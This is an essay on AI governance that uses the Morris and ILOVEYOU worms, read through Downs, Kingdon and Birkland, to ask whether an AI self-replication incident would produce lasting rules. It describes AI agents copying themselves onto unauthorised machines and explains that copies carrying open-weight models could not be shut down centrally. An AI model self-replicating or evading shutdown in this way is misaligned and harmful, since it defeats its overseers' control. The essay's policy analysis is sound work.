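# Would a self-replicating AI incident lead to effective governance? The evidence from computer worms

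## What counts as a self-replicating AI incident, and as effective governance

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. Since 1988 worms have repeatedly disrupted networks and alarmed governments, though none has caused a catastrophe. AI systems have now copied themselves between machines in laboratory tests, so a similar outbreak could involve software that changes its methods when one fails. The question is whether governments would respond with lasting rules if such an outbreak happened outside the laboratory and did real damage, but ended without a disaster.

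People who worry about AI disagree about whether a self-replicating AI incident would lead to effective governance. Some expect a limited accident to frighten legislators into passing strong rules while there is still time, which years of warnings have not done. Others expect a few weeks of alarm and a hearing or two, but no lasting change. If the first group is right, preparing draft laws now is a good use of effort, but relying on an accident to bring about regulation is a poor plan if the second group is right.

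GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI policy, says cybersecurity became a government concern the day after the 1988 worm, and advises against waiting for AI's own "first worm". Its other examples support different conclusions. China criminalized editing human embryos for birth only after a scientist announced the first genetically modified babies in 2018, so a shock produced a binding rule. Nuclear arms control took a near-war over Cuba and two decades of escalation. Picking examples this way can support almost any forecast. Worms are a better test because there have been many of them, they resemble one another, and most are old enough to show which reforms survived.

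### The event in question

Some worms spread only when a user opens a file, while others spread without human help through software flaws that are reachable over the network. The usual fix is a patch, a software update that closes a known flaw, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it. Whoever released a worm may also keep control of the machines it infects. A group of infected machines under one controller is a botnet, which the controller can use to send spam or flood a website with traffic. Incident response teams receive reports of attacks, warn others and coordinate repairs. The first, CERT, was set up in the aftermath of the 1988 worm.

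An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Its main parts are the model, which is a very large set of files, and a much smaller program that connects the model to its tools. How an outbreak could end depends greatly on where the model runs. If copies of the small program all rely on a model on its developer's own servers, the developer can cut them off. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, beyond its developer's control. If the copies carry such a model with them, nobody can shut them all down centrally, and defenders would have to clear them machine by machine, as they do with a worm.

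A self-replicating AI incident is an event outside the laboratory in which an AI system copies itself, or the means to run itself, onto machines where nobody authorised it. Those means include a small program that calls a remote model through a stolen account. The definition excludes some serious events. An ordinary worm that a criminal wrote with an AI model's help does not count, because no AI system spreads. Neither does an agent that breaks into a company's servers and steals data but leaves no copy of itself there.

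The hypothetical event has four further features. It happens on real machines whose owners did not agree to take part. The public knows about it, because an incident that a company discovers and quietly repairs puts no pressure on anybody. It does costly damage, on the scale of the worse worms. It causes no mass deaths. This last condition excludes the easiest case for strong rules, so the event has to work as a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming event, well short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger. There is a separate literature on whether AI warning shots would work at all. Political scientists have studied how shocks of any kind turn into policy for half a century, and three of their accounts give usefully different predictions.

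### Downs: attention fades, offices remain

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition alarms some experts but not the public. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, the public becomes alarmed, often after a dramatic event, and euphorically confident that society can fix the problem soon. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would require money and sacrifices by groups that benefit from things as they are. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but which millions of people want to keep driving. In the fourth stage, interest declines because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and some get bored. By this time, another issue is usually entering its own second stage. In the fifth, post-problem stage, the issue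 gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs said that problems that go through the cycle have three features: only a minority suffers much from the problem, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. Worms fit rather well. Any given outbreak leaves most people's computers uninfected. The weaknesses that worms exploit come from companies releasing software quickly and selling it cheaply, which suits both buyers and sellers. And an outbreak is newsworthy only while it is spreading. A contained AI outbreak would probably fit too, although software that appears to act on its own might hold the public's interest for longer.

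The last stage of Downs's cycle is less bleak than readers often assume. While attention is high, governments create new institutions and programmes, and these, Downs wrote, "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that ran the US War on Poverty from 1964, which still existed when he wrote and had achieved some successes on a budget far below what the task needed. The example is weaker evidence now. The office lasted eleven years, longer than the public stays interested in most issues, but Congress replaced it with a successor agency in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981.

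Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood (1985) tested part of Downs's account on the record of US government reorganisation. They found that activity in a policy area peaked in the period of greatest public concern or the one immediately after. If Downs is right, an outbreak should bring a burst of coverage and large promises, followed by second thoughts once the cost to industry becomes clear. Any new office should appear early and outlast the public's interest, though with less money than its founders hoped for.

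### Kingdon: the draft has to exist already

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) addresses a different question, which is why a government acts on one idea and not another. According to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, Kingdon based his answer on observing US health and transport policy. He describes three "streams" that run more or less independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years and often with no particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood, and pressure from interest groups. When the three meet, a policy window opens, and for a limited period a proposal that had no chance before can pass.

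Many policy windows open, but most close without being used. In their account of the theory, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to consider options from scratch. A solution may therefore have to be ready before a government notices the problem, rather than written after the government has studied it.

Kingdon's theory makes a more specific prediction than Downs's. A law passed after an outbreak should resemble a proposal that already existed, and may fit the outbreak only loosely. If there was no such proposal, little should follow, however bad the damage. Luck also plays a large part, since an election or a war in the same month can close the policy window.

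The theory has more trouble explaining why most policy areas stay the same for years while these streams keep flowing. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) takes an answer from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who wrote in 1993 of "policy monopolies", which are stable conditions that control both how an issue is defined and who has access to the institutions that deal with it. Policy changes when a monopoly breaks down. The early argument over what happened in an outbreak can therefore affect policy. If the accepted explanation is that careless owners failed to install a patch, the remedy is advice to owners, but if it is that the manufacturer sold a defective product, the remedy may be a law about manufacturers.

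### Birkland: change is not the same as learning

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, meaning sudden, visible events that push a problem onto the political agenda. Some have much more effect on the agenda than others. According to lecture slides about the book on MIT OpenCourseWare, the difference depends on media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many participants join the discussion, and the tone they take towards existing policy.

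Damage is only one item on that list, and the contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes shows why the others matter. The slides sort testimony before Congress by subject. Witnesses who spoke about a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, while those who spoke about earthquakes in general talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Witnesses on hurricanes talked about relief whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane. Earthquakes had a group of people who kept arguing for prevention between disasters, and hurricanes had much less of one. On this view, whether software security had such a group in any given year, and whether AI safety has one now, should matter as much as the size of the outbreak.

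The second book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), covers what happens after the agenda has changed. The political scientist Reiners (2007) explains in *Review of Lessons of Disaster* that Birkland separates mere policy change from learning. A government under pressure can always change something. Birkland (2009) writes that mass-casualty attacks and disasters create domestic pressure to "do something", and adds that it is worth asking whether policymakers drew the correct lessons.

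For natural hazards, experts agreed that the money should go to mitigation, which means reducing damage before a disaster strikes, but politicians gained far more from providing relief. Birkland reports that from 1988 to the middle of 1996, spending under the main federal mitigation provision was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief. The law also released that mitigation money only after a disaster. Rebuilding is the best time to build differently, but people who were rebuilding wanted their old town back and paid little attention to the next flood.

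Birkland would therefore expect governments to do a lot after an outbreak, but to spend on clean-up and faster response and do less about whatever let it happen. Birkland also gives a reason to doubt Downs's claim about persistence. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which built local partnerships to reduce hazards. When an earthquake near Olympia, Washington, did little damage in Seattle in 2001, supporters credited the programme. The Bush administration ended it the same year, and an attempt in Congress to restore $25 million failed. Birkland thinks it was easy to end because it was one FEMA director's initiative and Congress had never required it. The programme was also too young to have firm evidence of its value, and it had few local champions. Downs and Birkland may both be right if the institutions that persist are those that can be removed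 only by passing a law.

### Four questions for each outbreak

To compare outbreaks, we define durable policy as a binding rule or a funded body that addresses the cause of an incident and still operates five years later. We can apply this definition to any case by asking four questions.

*What was adopted?* Laws, regulations, new agencies, budgets, and security practices that companies took up all count. Speeches do not count, and hearings and inquiries count only if they led to one of these measures.

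*Was it binding or funded?* Congress passed a Federal Flood Insurance Act in 1956, but the programme never started because the House of Representatives refused to fund it. Someone counting statutes would still count the Act as a response to floods. Voluntary guidance may be funded, but anyone can ignore it.

*Did it address the cause?* This is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because an outbreak has several causes at once: a flaw, the firm that shipped it, the owner who left it unfixed, and the person who wrote the worm. A workable test is whether the outbreak would have been less likely, or smaller, if the measure had been in force the day before. A rule against shipping devices with a shared default password passes if that is how the worm got in. A fund for victims fails. An incident response team passes in part, because early warning can limit the spread but doesn't fix the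 flaws. Some measures make things worse. Birkland explains that US flood insurance required communities to adopt building standards but also kept premiums artificially low, which subsidised building on land that floods.

*Was it still operating five years later?* Five years is somewhat arbitrary, but it is long enough for public attention to move on, and longer than a US presidential term, so most measures have to survive at least one election. Project Impact fails this test, and the Office of Economic Opportunity passes.

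The four questions set a minimum, because a measure that lapsed or never addressed the cause can hardly have protected anyone from the next outbreak. A measure that passes all four may still be ineffective. An agency can last for decades without enough money to do its job, and a good rule can go unenforced.

### Did the outbreak cause the change?

A law passed after an outbreak was not necessarily caused by it. Governments would have acted on computer security anyway as more of life moved onto computers, and with enough worms and enough laws, some will fall close together by chance. The timing that Peters and Hogwood found does not establish causation either, because another factor, such as a president's campaign on an issue, can raise public concern and lead to the reorganisation of departments at the same time. The claim that cybersecurity governance began the day after a worm therefore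 needs checking.

The most useful evidence of whether an outbreak led to a law is usually which laws and proposals already existed the day before the outbreak. Suppose a law passes eight months after an outbreak. If a bill with the same clauses was already heading for a comfortable majority, the outbreak added little. If the bill had sat in committee for years and then moved, the outbreak probably prompted its passage but did not shape its content. New clauses aimed at the weakness the worm used would suggest that the outbreak shaped the content too. International rules need special care because they take so long to negotiate. If the European Union adopts a directive six weeks after an outbreak, the text comes from earlier negotiations, even if ministers credit the outbreak.

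The outbreak may still have mattered even if a draft of the law already existed. Under Kingdon's theory, we should expect to find an earlier draft behind any successful response. The draft does narrow the claim from "the worm produced this law" to "the worm got this law passed in that year". The narrower claim is still important for anyone hoping that an AI outbreak will bring good rules, because it implies that someone has to write the rules before the outbreak.

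A study can also give an outbreak too little credit by ending its search for new laws too soon. Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977, and Birkland lists it as an answer to concerns raised by earthquakes in Alaska (1964) and San Fernando (1971), among other events. A search that stopped a year after each disaster would have missed that connection, but it would have caught the Hazard Mitigation and Relocation Assistance Act of 1993. This act responded directly to that year's floods in the Midwest, and it mainly enlarged an existing programme. The count also has to include the worms that changed nothing, because a list of only the outbreaks that preceded famous laws would make shocks look more productive than they are.

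Explaining why a policy ended requires the same care. A measure that has disappeared after five years may have faded as Downs would expect, been displaced by a bigger shock, or both. Interest in disaster mitigation was already weakening in Washington when the attacks of September 11, 2001 shifted FEMA's focus to terrorism. After that, according to Birkland, arguments for a successor to Project Impact had no chance of succeeding.

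## The Morris worm, 1988

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. The internet was then a research network that connected about 60,000 computers at universities, laboratories and military sites, and many of the people who ran them knew one another. By the next morning the worm had disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States.

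### Why the machines overloaded

The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two programs that came with a widely used version of the Unix operating system, guessing passwords, or using a feature that let people move between trusted machines without a password. The harm came from the number of copies, each of which used some of the machine's processing time. The worm destroyed no files and leaked no data.

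Morris had tried to prevent this. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling in his criminal appeal, he wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he made it check each computer for an existing copy before installing another. He worried that administrators would program their machines to report a copy that was not there. To get around this, he had the worm install itself one in every seven times a machine reported a copy. He also counted on people shutting their computers down every week or two, which would clear out accumulated copies.

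Both safeguards depended on the worm returning to the same machine only occasionally, but it returned constantly. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Eugene Spafford's 2003 account of the outbreak, mentions a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department that logged more than 225 attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If one in seven of that many attempts left an extra copy, the machine would be running about 32 extra copies by the end of that period.

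Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist who studied the worm's code, describes the rule slightly differently. He says one copy in seven never checked for others. Copies that did check and were due to quit spent some time guessing passwords first. The check could also fail on heavily loaded machines, where it was needed most. When Morris saw what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 a.m. anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm. The network was so clogged that the message took more than a day to get through.

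### Where the figure of 6,000 machines comes from

Nobody counted the machines infected by the Morris worm, because that was nobody's job. Most accounts put the total at 6,000, or a tenth of the internet, and GW Regulatory Studies Center, for instance, gives the 10% as fact. According to *Computer Security* (1989), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, the number came from press accounts. It reportedly began as an estimate that 10% of the machines at MIT had the worm, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. Both figures therefore come from the same guess about one university, and other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines.

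A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that the worm infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers. Spafford's estimate is 3,000 to 6,000. The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher put it at between $100,000 and $10 million. Two large government sites estimated their own losses, mostly in staff time, at $72,500 and $100,000.

So the worm was a small event even on the highest estimates, but experts told GAO that with slight changes it could have erased files, or altered them for weeks without being noticed. It worked roughly as a warning shot is supposed to, because officials reacted at least as much to what might have happened as to the damage they could see.

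### Two days of improvised repair

There was no plan for such an emergency, and people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue did most of the repair work, coordinating largely through people they already knew. Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a first patch before 6 a.m. on Thursday, November 3. Gene Spafford at Purdue forwarded a warning to about 30 other administrators, and the group became a mailing list with more than 300 members.

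Much of this effort went to waste, because the repairers depended on the network that the worm was clogging. Many sites had disconnected themselves for safety and so could not receive the patch. A mail fault kept Purdue's explanation of one of the flaws from leaving campus. People at Berkeley and MIT knew the first patch was not enough on its own, but twelve hours passed before someone at Purdue discovered this independently and warned everyone else. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert and could not tell which of several conflicting fixes to trust. Even so, most sites were rid of the worm by Friday evening.

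On November 8, more than 75 researchers and administrators met at Fort Meade, Maryland, to review the incident. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) credits the computer science "old boy network", rather than government staff, with stopping the worm. The attendees unanimously agreed on eleven recommendations. They wanted a 24-hour coordination centre, a response team, a bank of telephone lines for distributing patches if the network went down, and a way to check that patches were genuine. They also asked for better training and backups, and for a single government office to deal with the press.

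The eleven recommendations included no action for the companies that had sold the flawed software. Six days after the outbreak, the people who understood it best had already defined the problem, in Baumgartner and Jones's sense, as mainly a failure of coordination.

### When CERT began

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had developed the network, was the first agency to act. It founded a response body, CERT, but sources disagree about how soon. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation essay that likens a recent AI incident to the worm, mentions later testimony that CERT appeared within 72 hours. Other sources give twelve days or five weeks.

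The 72-hour figure probably comes from the time two DARPA researchers, Bill Scherlis and Stephen Squires, spent answering calls and coordinating the work at Berkeley and MIT. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that they did this for 72 hours. Scherlis then wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On November 14, twelve days after the worm's release, DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start the team there.

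Documents from the time support this version. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), which officials cleared by telephone on November 18, mentions a prototype centre that the institute was already starting for DARPA. DARPA (1988) publicly announced CERT on December 6, although one surviving copy of the press release is dated December 13. DARPA therefore decided to create CERT twelve days after the worm's release and announced it after nearly five weeks. Spafford writes that a separate break-in on November 29 prompted the decision. That is hard to reconcile with the November 18 date, though the break-in may have sped up the process.

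CERT started with a very small staff. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response from 1989 to 2005, describes a "handshake agreement" between DARPA and the institute. Richard Pethia, a manager there, took charge. The first emergency call came on the night of the announcement, and by the end of that week he had found four colleagues to help part-time. Some of the early staff had no experience of computer security. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, joined because the team was short of people, and she later became a leader in helping other teams get started. By the time of the GAO audit, CERT had a core of five and more than 100 outside specialists on call, but it had no authority to enforce its recommendations.

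Kingdon's theory does not fit this episode well, since nobody seems to have had a plan for CERT ready before the worm. But Kingdon was mainly explaining decisions that need wide political agreement, and creating CERT needed hardly any, because one agency could pay for a handful of staff out of its existing budget without asking Congress.

The Defense Department proposed a more ambitious national centre, staffed day and night and run jointly by the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body. The centre was to be modelled on CERT. According to Spafford, no such centre followed at the time, and the new Department of Homeland Security did not announce a partnership with CERT to build a national response capability until 2003.

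### Fifteen years of building trust

DARPA intended CERT to serve only the internet's research users and expected other networks to set up their own teams. The Department of Energy started one in February 1989, and NASA and the armed forces soon did too. CERT and NIST held a first workshop for responders that summer.

A few months later another worm showed why the teams needed to talk to each other. The worm, called Worms Against Nuclear Killers, infected machines around the world on DECnet, a separate type of network. Scientists at different sites analysed it independently, and small errors in their work kept them from realising that they all had the same program. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams set up a joint "CERT System", which in 1992 became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). It was meant to be international, but nine of the eleven founding members were US government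 agencies, and when NIST announced FIRST publicly in March 1993, only five of its 21 teams came from outside the United States.

Slayton and Clarke argue that trust was the hard part. A team that reports an attack reveals its own weaknesses, and a team that receives a patch from a stranger has to decide whether to run it. In 1988 people trusted one another because they knew one another, but that could not continue as the internet grew. FIRST required each new member to be nominated by an existing one and approved by two-thirds of its steering committee. By 1996 it had 59 members, 42 of them American. When the Melissa virus spread by e-mail in March 1999, FIRST took almost four days to compile its members' reports into a worldwide summary, and one participant remembered that "most of the global map was blank."

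Attempts to centralise the work met resistance. European academic networks paid for a common coordinator, EuroCERT, from 1997, but some national teams thought it competed with them, and the teams could not agree on its purpose. It closed in September 1999. From 2000 a more modest successor, Trusted Introducer, listed known teams and, for a fee, checked whether they met written standards. By the end of 2001 it had listed 55 teams but accredited only eight, and by 2006 it had accredited 48. Teams in Asia and the Pacific founded their own association in 2003. A common format for exchanging incident data took from 2000 to 2007 to become an internet standard, and by then it had so many options that one of its early users mocked it.

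CERT is only a partial example of a quick institutional response. DARPA took twelve days to agree to set up a team, but teams in different countries took more than fifteen years to build a system they could rely on, and even that was a regional patchwork.

### The 1989 audit and its recommendation

Representative Edward Markey, who chaired the House subcommittee on telecommunications, had written to GAO on October 14, 1988, nearly three weeks before the worm. After further discussions with his office, GAO focused on the worm. The auditors found that nobody was responsible for security across the whole internet, that many sites maintained their own machines poorly, and that the system for producing and installing patches did not work.

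GAO's account of the patching could describe almost any later outbreak. Berkeley posted fixes within two days and Sun Microsystems reportedly published one within five, but more than a month after the worm several other vendors had reportedly supplied none. Some vendors preferred to wait for the next edition of their software, which could take six to nine months. Officials at one large company said that a single fix might require a dozen different patches, that each had to be tested in case it opened new holes, and that sending them out could cost millions of dollars. They also did not know who all their customers were. Many of the customers' system managers were researchers doing the job part-time, and some avoided new software because it might contain new errors.

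Intruders soon exploited both vendors' delays in issuing fixes and sites' failure to patch every machine. In November and December 1988 they broke into several sites through a different flaw, for which Berkeley had sent out a patch in October. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they got in through machines whose vendor had not yet issued a fix. Mitre, a research organisation, had applied Berkeley's patch to many of its computers but not to the one the intruders found.

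GAO recommended that the President's Science Advisor bring together the agencies that funded the network and form a group to set security policy for the whole internet. It hoped the group would also develop a policy on fixing flaws, but it proposed no requirements for vendors. Markey's subcommittee took up the report at a hearing on July 20, 1989, which the Los Angeles Times covered under the headline "Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses."

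GAO lists the recommendation as "Closed – Not Implemented". The White House science office did not intend to follow it, and said that anything it did would depend on a pending bill to create a new national research network. Congress held a hearing on the subject eight months after the worm, but the administration was not willing to set up even a committee.

### *United States v. Morris*

Prosecutors used an existing law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act made it a crime to intentionally access a "federal interest computer" without authorization and, by doing so, damage information or prevent others from using the machine, if the losses came to $1,000 or more within a year. In 1989 it was unclear whether this covered a worm. GAO pointed out that the Act did not define "access", and that a program that only slowed a computer might not count as preventing its use.

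Morris did not deny writing the worm. He mainly argued that the word "intentionally" in the law applied to the damage as well as the access, so the government had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers. The government replied that it only had to prove that he meant to get in. The Second Circuit agreed with the government, mostly because of how Congress had changed the law's wording. The 1984 version stated the mental requirement twice, once before the access and once before the damage, while the 1986 version stated it only before the access. Somebody who deliberately broke into a computer was therefore liable for harm that he caused by mistake.

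Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, because he had legitimate accounts on networked computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges rejected this too. He had used the mail program to get into other people's machines rather than to send mail, and the worm had guessed passwords on computers where he had no account.

A jury convicted Morris in January 1990. The court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, but no prison time. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

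### What Congress did

Representative Wally Herger introduced the Computer Virus Eradication Act in the summer of 1988, before the worm was released, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. He reintroduced it in 1989 as H.R. 55, which would have made it a crime to put commands into a program knowing that they might cause loss, or to pass on such a program to someone who didn't know about the commands. A rival bill, the Computer Protection Act (H.R. 287), dealt with the deliberate sabotage of computers. Both would have allowed victims to sue. Neither became law, even though the worm had just been front-page news across the country. Part of the reason may be that the gap in the law looked less urgent once a jury had convicted Morris under the existing Act.

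In 1994, as part of that year's large crime bill, Congress rewrote the provision under which Morris was convicted. It became a crime to knowingly transmit a harmful program or command, whether or not the person had broken into a computer. People who were merely reckless faced a lighter penalty than those who intended damage, and victims gained a right to sue. A commission at Cornell had concluded that Morris probably did not mean to cause chaos but showed "reckless disregard" for the consequences, so under the 1994 wording he might well have faced only a misdemeanour charge.

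At most, the worm and the trial contributed to this law by helping to show legislators where the old wording was awkward. The law came nearly six years after the worm, and its right to sue and its focus on spreading harmful code were already in the 1989 bills.

### No duty on software makers

Each of these measures was aimed at attackers or the people who clean up after them, and none required anything of the companies whose products the worm had exploited. One of the two flaws was the mail program's testing feature, which many vendors and administrators had left switched on. The other was a well-known kind of programming mistake, in which a program accepts more input than it has room for.

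At the time, some people thought that the vendors deserved punishment more than Morris did. The Foundation for American Innovation mentions a Washington Post reader who found it ironic that vendors were blaming Morris for holes they had shipped. But the argument was mostly about Morris, whom some saw as a vandal and others as a folk hero. Spafford rejected the view that the victims had brought it on themselves, which he compared to blaming someone whose house has burned down for not building it of metal. His comparison is a good defense of the people whose computers were infected, but it does not excuse the vendors who sold them software with security holes.

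There was a reasonable case for leaving vendors alone in 1988. The network was a research tool with little commercial use, the losses were probably below $10 million, and the most responsive supplier, Berkeley, was a university. But market pressure did not make software secure either. As Slayton and Clarke explain, buyers cannot easily judge how secure a product is, so its maker has little incentive to spend money on security. Spafford found in 2003 that the kind of programming mistake the worm had exploited accounted for more than a quarter of all reported flaws, and that researchers were reporting 20 to 30 serious flaws in widely used software every week. Unix suppliers did eventually choose to correct one weakness that the worm had used, by moving encrypted passwords into a file that ordinary users could not read.

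### The four questions

*What was adopted?* The main results were CERT, the other response teams and FIRST. The Internet Activities Board, a technical body, also issued a statement of ethics for internet users in February 1989. The 1994 amendment counts as a result only with the reservations above.

CERT had funding but no power to compel anyone. Joining FIRST and following the ethics statement were both voluntary. The only binding rule was the criminal law, which applied to attackers.

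*Did it address the cause?* The response addressed the cause only in part. If CERT had existed on November 1, 1988, it could have shortened the clean-up by spreading the patches faster and telling Los Alamos which ones to trust. But the outbreak would have been nearly as large, because the worm had infected most of its victims by early Thursday morning, around the time the first patch appeared. The 1994 amendment did not address the cause, because releasing the worm was already a crime and that had not deterred Morris. GAO's proposed policy group might have dealt with slow patching, but it was never created.

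CERT easily passes the test of still operating five years later. In 2015 it was still running under Pethia, its first director, and there were 316 response teams in 69 countries. CERT started with a handshake, so its survival counts against the idea that only institutions backed by a law last. It may have survived because it had work from its first night and kept gaining users who would have missed it, which Project Impact never managed. By 2003, however, Spafford was complaining that CERT published its warnings weeks or months after the mailing lists did, if at all, and that it had played little part in the response to several recent worms.

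## The ILOVEYOU worm, 2000

By the end of the 1990s the internet connected ordinary offices and homes, most of them running Microsoft software. On March 26, 1999, CERT began receiving reports of Melissa, a program that spread through Microsoft Word documents attached to e-mails (CERT, 1999). When someone opened the document, Melissa mailed copies to the first 50 people in their address list. Most accounts call it a virus, though it spread as a worm does. Police arrested its author, David L. Smith, within a week, and he pleaded guilty that December. Three weeks after the outbreak, federal auditors told Congress that Melissa showed an urgent need for stronger protection of government systems (GAO, *Information Security*, 1999). ILOVEYOU, which caused a bigger outbreak thirteen months after Melissa, spread in much the same way.

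### A love letter in the inbox

On May 4, 2000, office workers in Asia began receiving e-mails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU", usually from people they knew. The attachment looked like a text file but was a script, a short program that Windows ran when the user opened it. The University of Queensland (2000) warned the next day that Windows did not always display the part of the filename that identified it as a script.

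Once running, the worm used Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail program, to send itself to everyone in the victim's address books. It replaced picture, music and video files with copies of itself and tried to install a program that stole passwords. Windows and Outlook were working as Microsoft had designed them, and the design let a script read an address book and send mail without asking the user. The worm therefore didn't need a programming mistake like the ones Morris had used. The moderator of Bugtraq (2000), a mailing list for security researchers, wrote that it "exploits no new flaws". CERT/CC (2000), as CERT was by then known, advised people to update their anti-virus software or switch off the scripting feature, but warned that switching it off might disable functions they wanted.

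Jack Brock, a GAO director, gave the best account of the outbreak in the US government when he testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later. In that testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock 2000), he gave two reasons why ILOVEYOU spread faster than Melissa. It mailed itself to whole address books rather than to 50 people, and it arrived on a working day, whereas Melissa had appeared just before a weekend. It began during business hours in Asia and reached Europe as people there were getting to work. Other people soon altered the script and released at least 14 versions of their own. Some got past filters that looked for the original subject line. One was disguised as a virus warning and could overwrite files that Windows needed to run.

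### How many machines, and how much money

Estimates of the worm's reach differ widely, partly because they count different things. By May 8, CERT/CC had reports from more than 650 sites covering over 500,000 computers, a minimum because many victims never filed a report. Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* (2000) put the number of users who received the worm at about 84 million, and the number it affected at 2.5 to 3 million. BBC News' *Plea to revive Love Bug charges* (2000) put the number of crippled computers at 45 million. Receiving the e-mail did no harm to anyone who deleted it, so counts of messages are a poor measure of damage. The Veterans Health Administration received seven million messages and spent about 240 hours recovering, while the Department of Labor needed more than 2,800 hours.

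Estimates of the worm's cost are unreliable. According to Brock, early ones ranged from $100 million to over $10 billion, and GAO had no basis for choosing among them. Reuters (2000) reported $7 billion in June. If the worm affected three million users, the early estimates range from about $33 to more than $3,300 per user. Most of the difference probably depends on how the estimators valued an hour without e-mail. Brock added that lost business and customer confidence are hard to price, and that companies were unlikely to disclose their full losses. The $10 billion figure, which still appears in lists of the costliest computer attacks, is therefore only a rough estimate.

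The effects on federal agencies are better documented. Parts of the Department of Health and Human Services had no e-mail for up to six days, and one official there said that a disease outbreak in the same week would have endangered the country. At NASA, the worm damaged at least 1,000 files, and some had no usable backup. The Social Security Administration took five days to recover fully. But key government services largely kept running, so the outbreak is fairly comparable to the limited AI incident in question.

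### Official warnings arrived after the worm

CERT's founders had hoped that early warning would limit the next outbreak. By 2000 the United States had several bodies for this purpose, but the fastest warning came from a private group through which financial companies shared information. It alerted its members at about 3 a.m. Eastern time on May 4. The National Infrastructure Protection Center at the FBI, which a 1998 presidential directive had made responsible for attack warnings, heard from an industry contact at 5:45. It spent two hours looking for confirmation before telling CERT and the incident response team for federal agencies, which started telephoning and faxing senior officials. The FBI centre posted a short public alert at 11 a.m. but gave no advice on dealing with the worm until 10 p.m.

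GAO asked 20 agencies how they had first learned of the worm. Twelve had heard from their own users, three from vendors, two from the news, one from colleagues in Europe, and only two from the federal response team. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureaucracy* (2000) quotes Keith Rhodes, another GAO director, telling a House subcommittee on May 10 that "getting a snippet from CNN was more valuable" than the official channels. Rhodes said officials had to review and approve each warning before it went out.

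The FBI centre had a reasonable explanation for its caution. Anti-virus companies were finding 20 to 30 new viruses a day, most of them fairly harmless, and recipients would soon have ignored the centre's warnings if it had issued one for each virus. But some of the other failures repeated those of 1988. NASA had trouble passing on warnings once its e-mail was down. Several agencies set their filters to block any message that mentioned ILOVEYOU, which also blocked the instructions for removing the worm.

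The agencies had learned from Melissa. According to Nextgov's *Cybersentries assailed again* (2000), most of them now had basic procedures for an e-mail outbreak, which they had lacked a year earlier. Brock recommended building on this with staff training, current anti-virus software, backup ways to communicate, regular independent audits and stronger central leadership. Members of Congress prepared a request for GAO to review the response teams. That October, Congress required yearly independent evaluations of each agency's security, but the sponsors had introduced the bill in November 1999, so the worm can at most have helped it pass.

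Brock also reported that seven of the 20 agencies had escaped widespread infection, largely because they did not use Outlook. His remedies covered agencies, their staff and the central government, but not the design of the software.

### A suspect but no crime

Internet providers traced the worm to a telephone line in a Manila apartment, which the Philippine National Bureau of Investigation raided on May 8. Investigators suspected Onel de Guzman, a former student at AMA Computer College, whose teachers had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that would steal internet passwords. According to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*, he acknowledged that he might have released the worm by accident but would not say whether he had written it.

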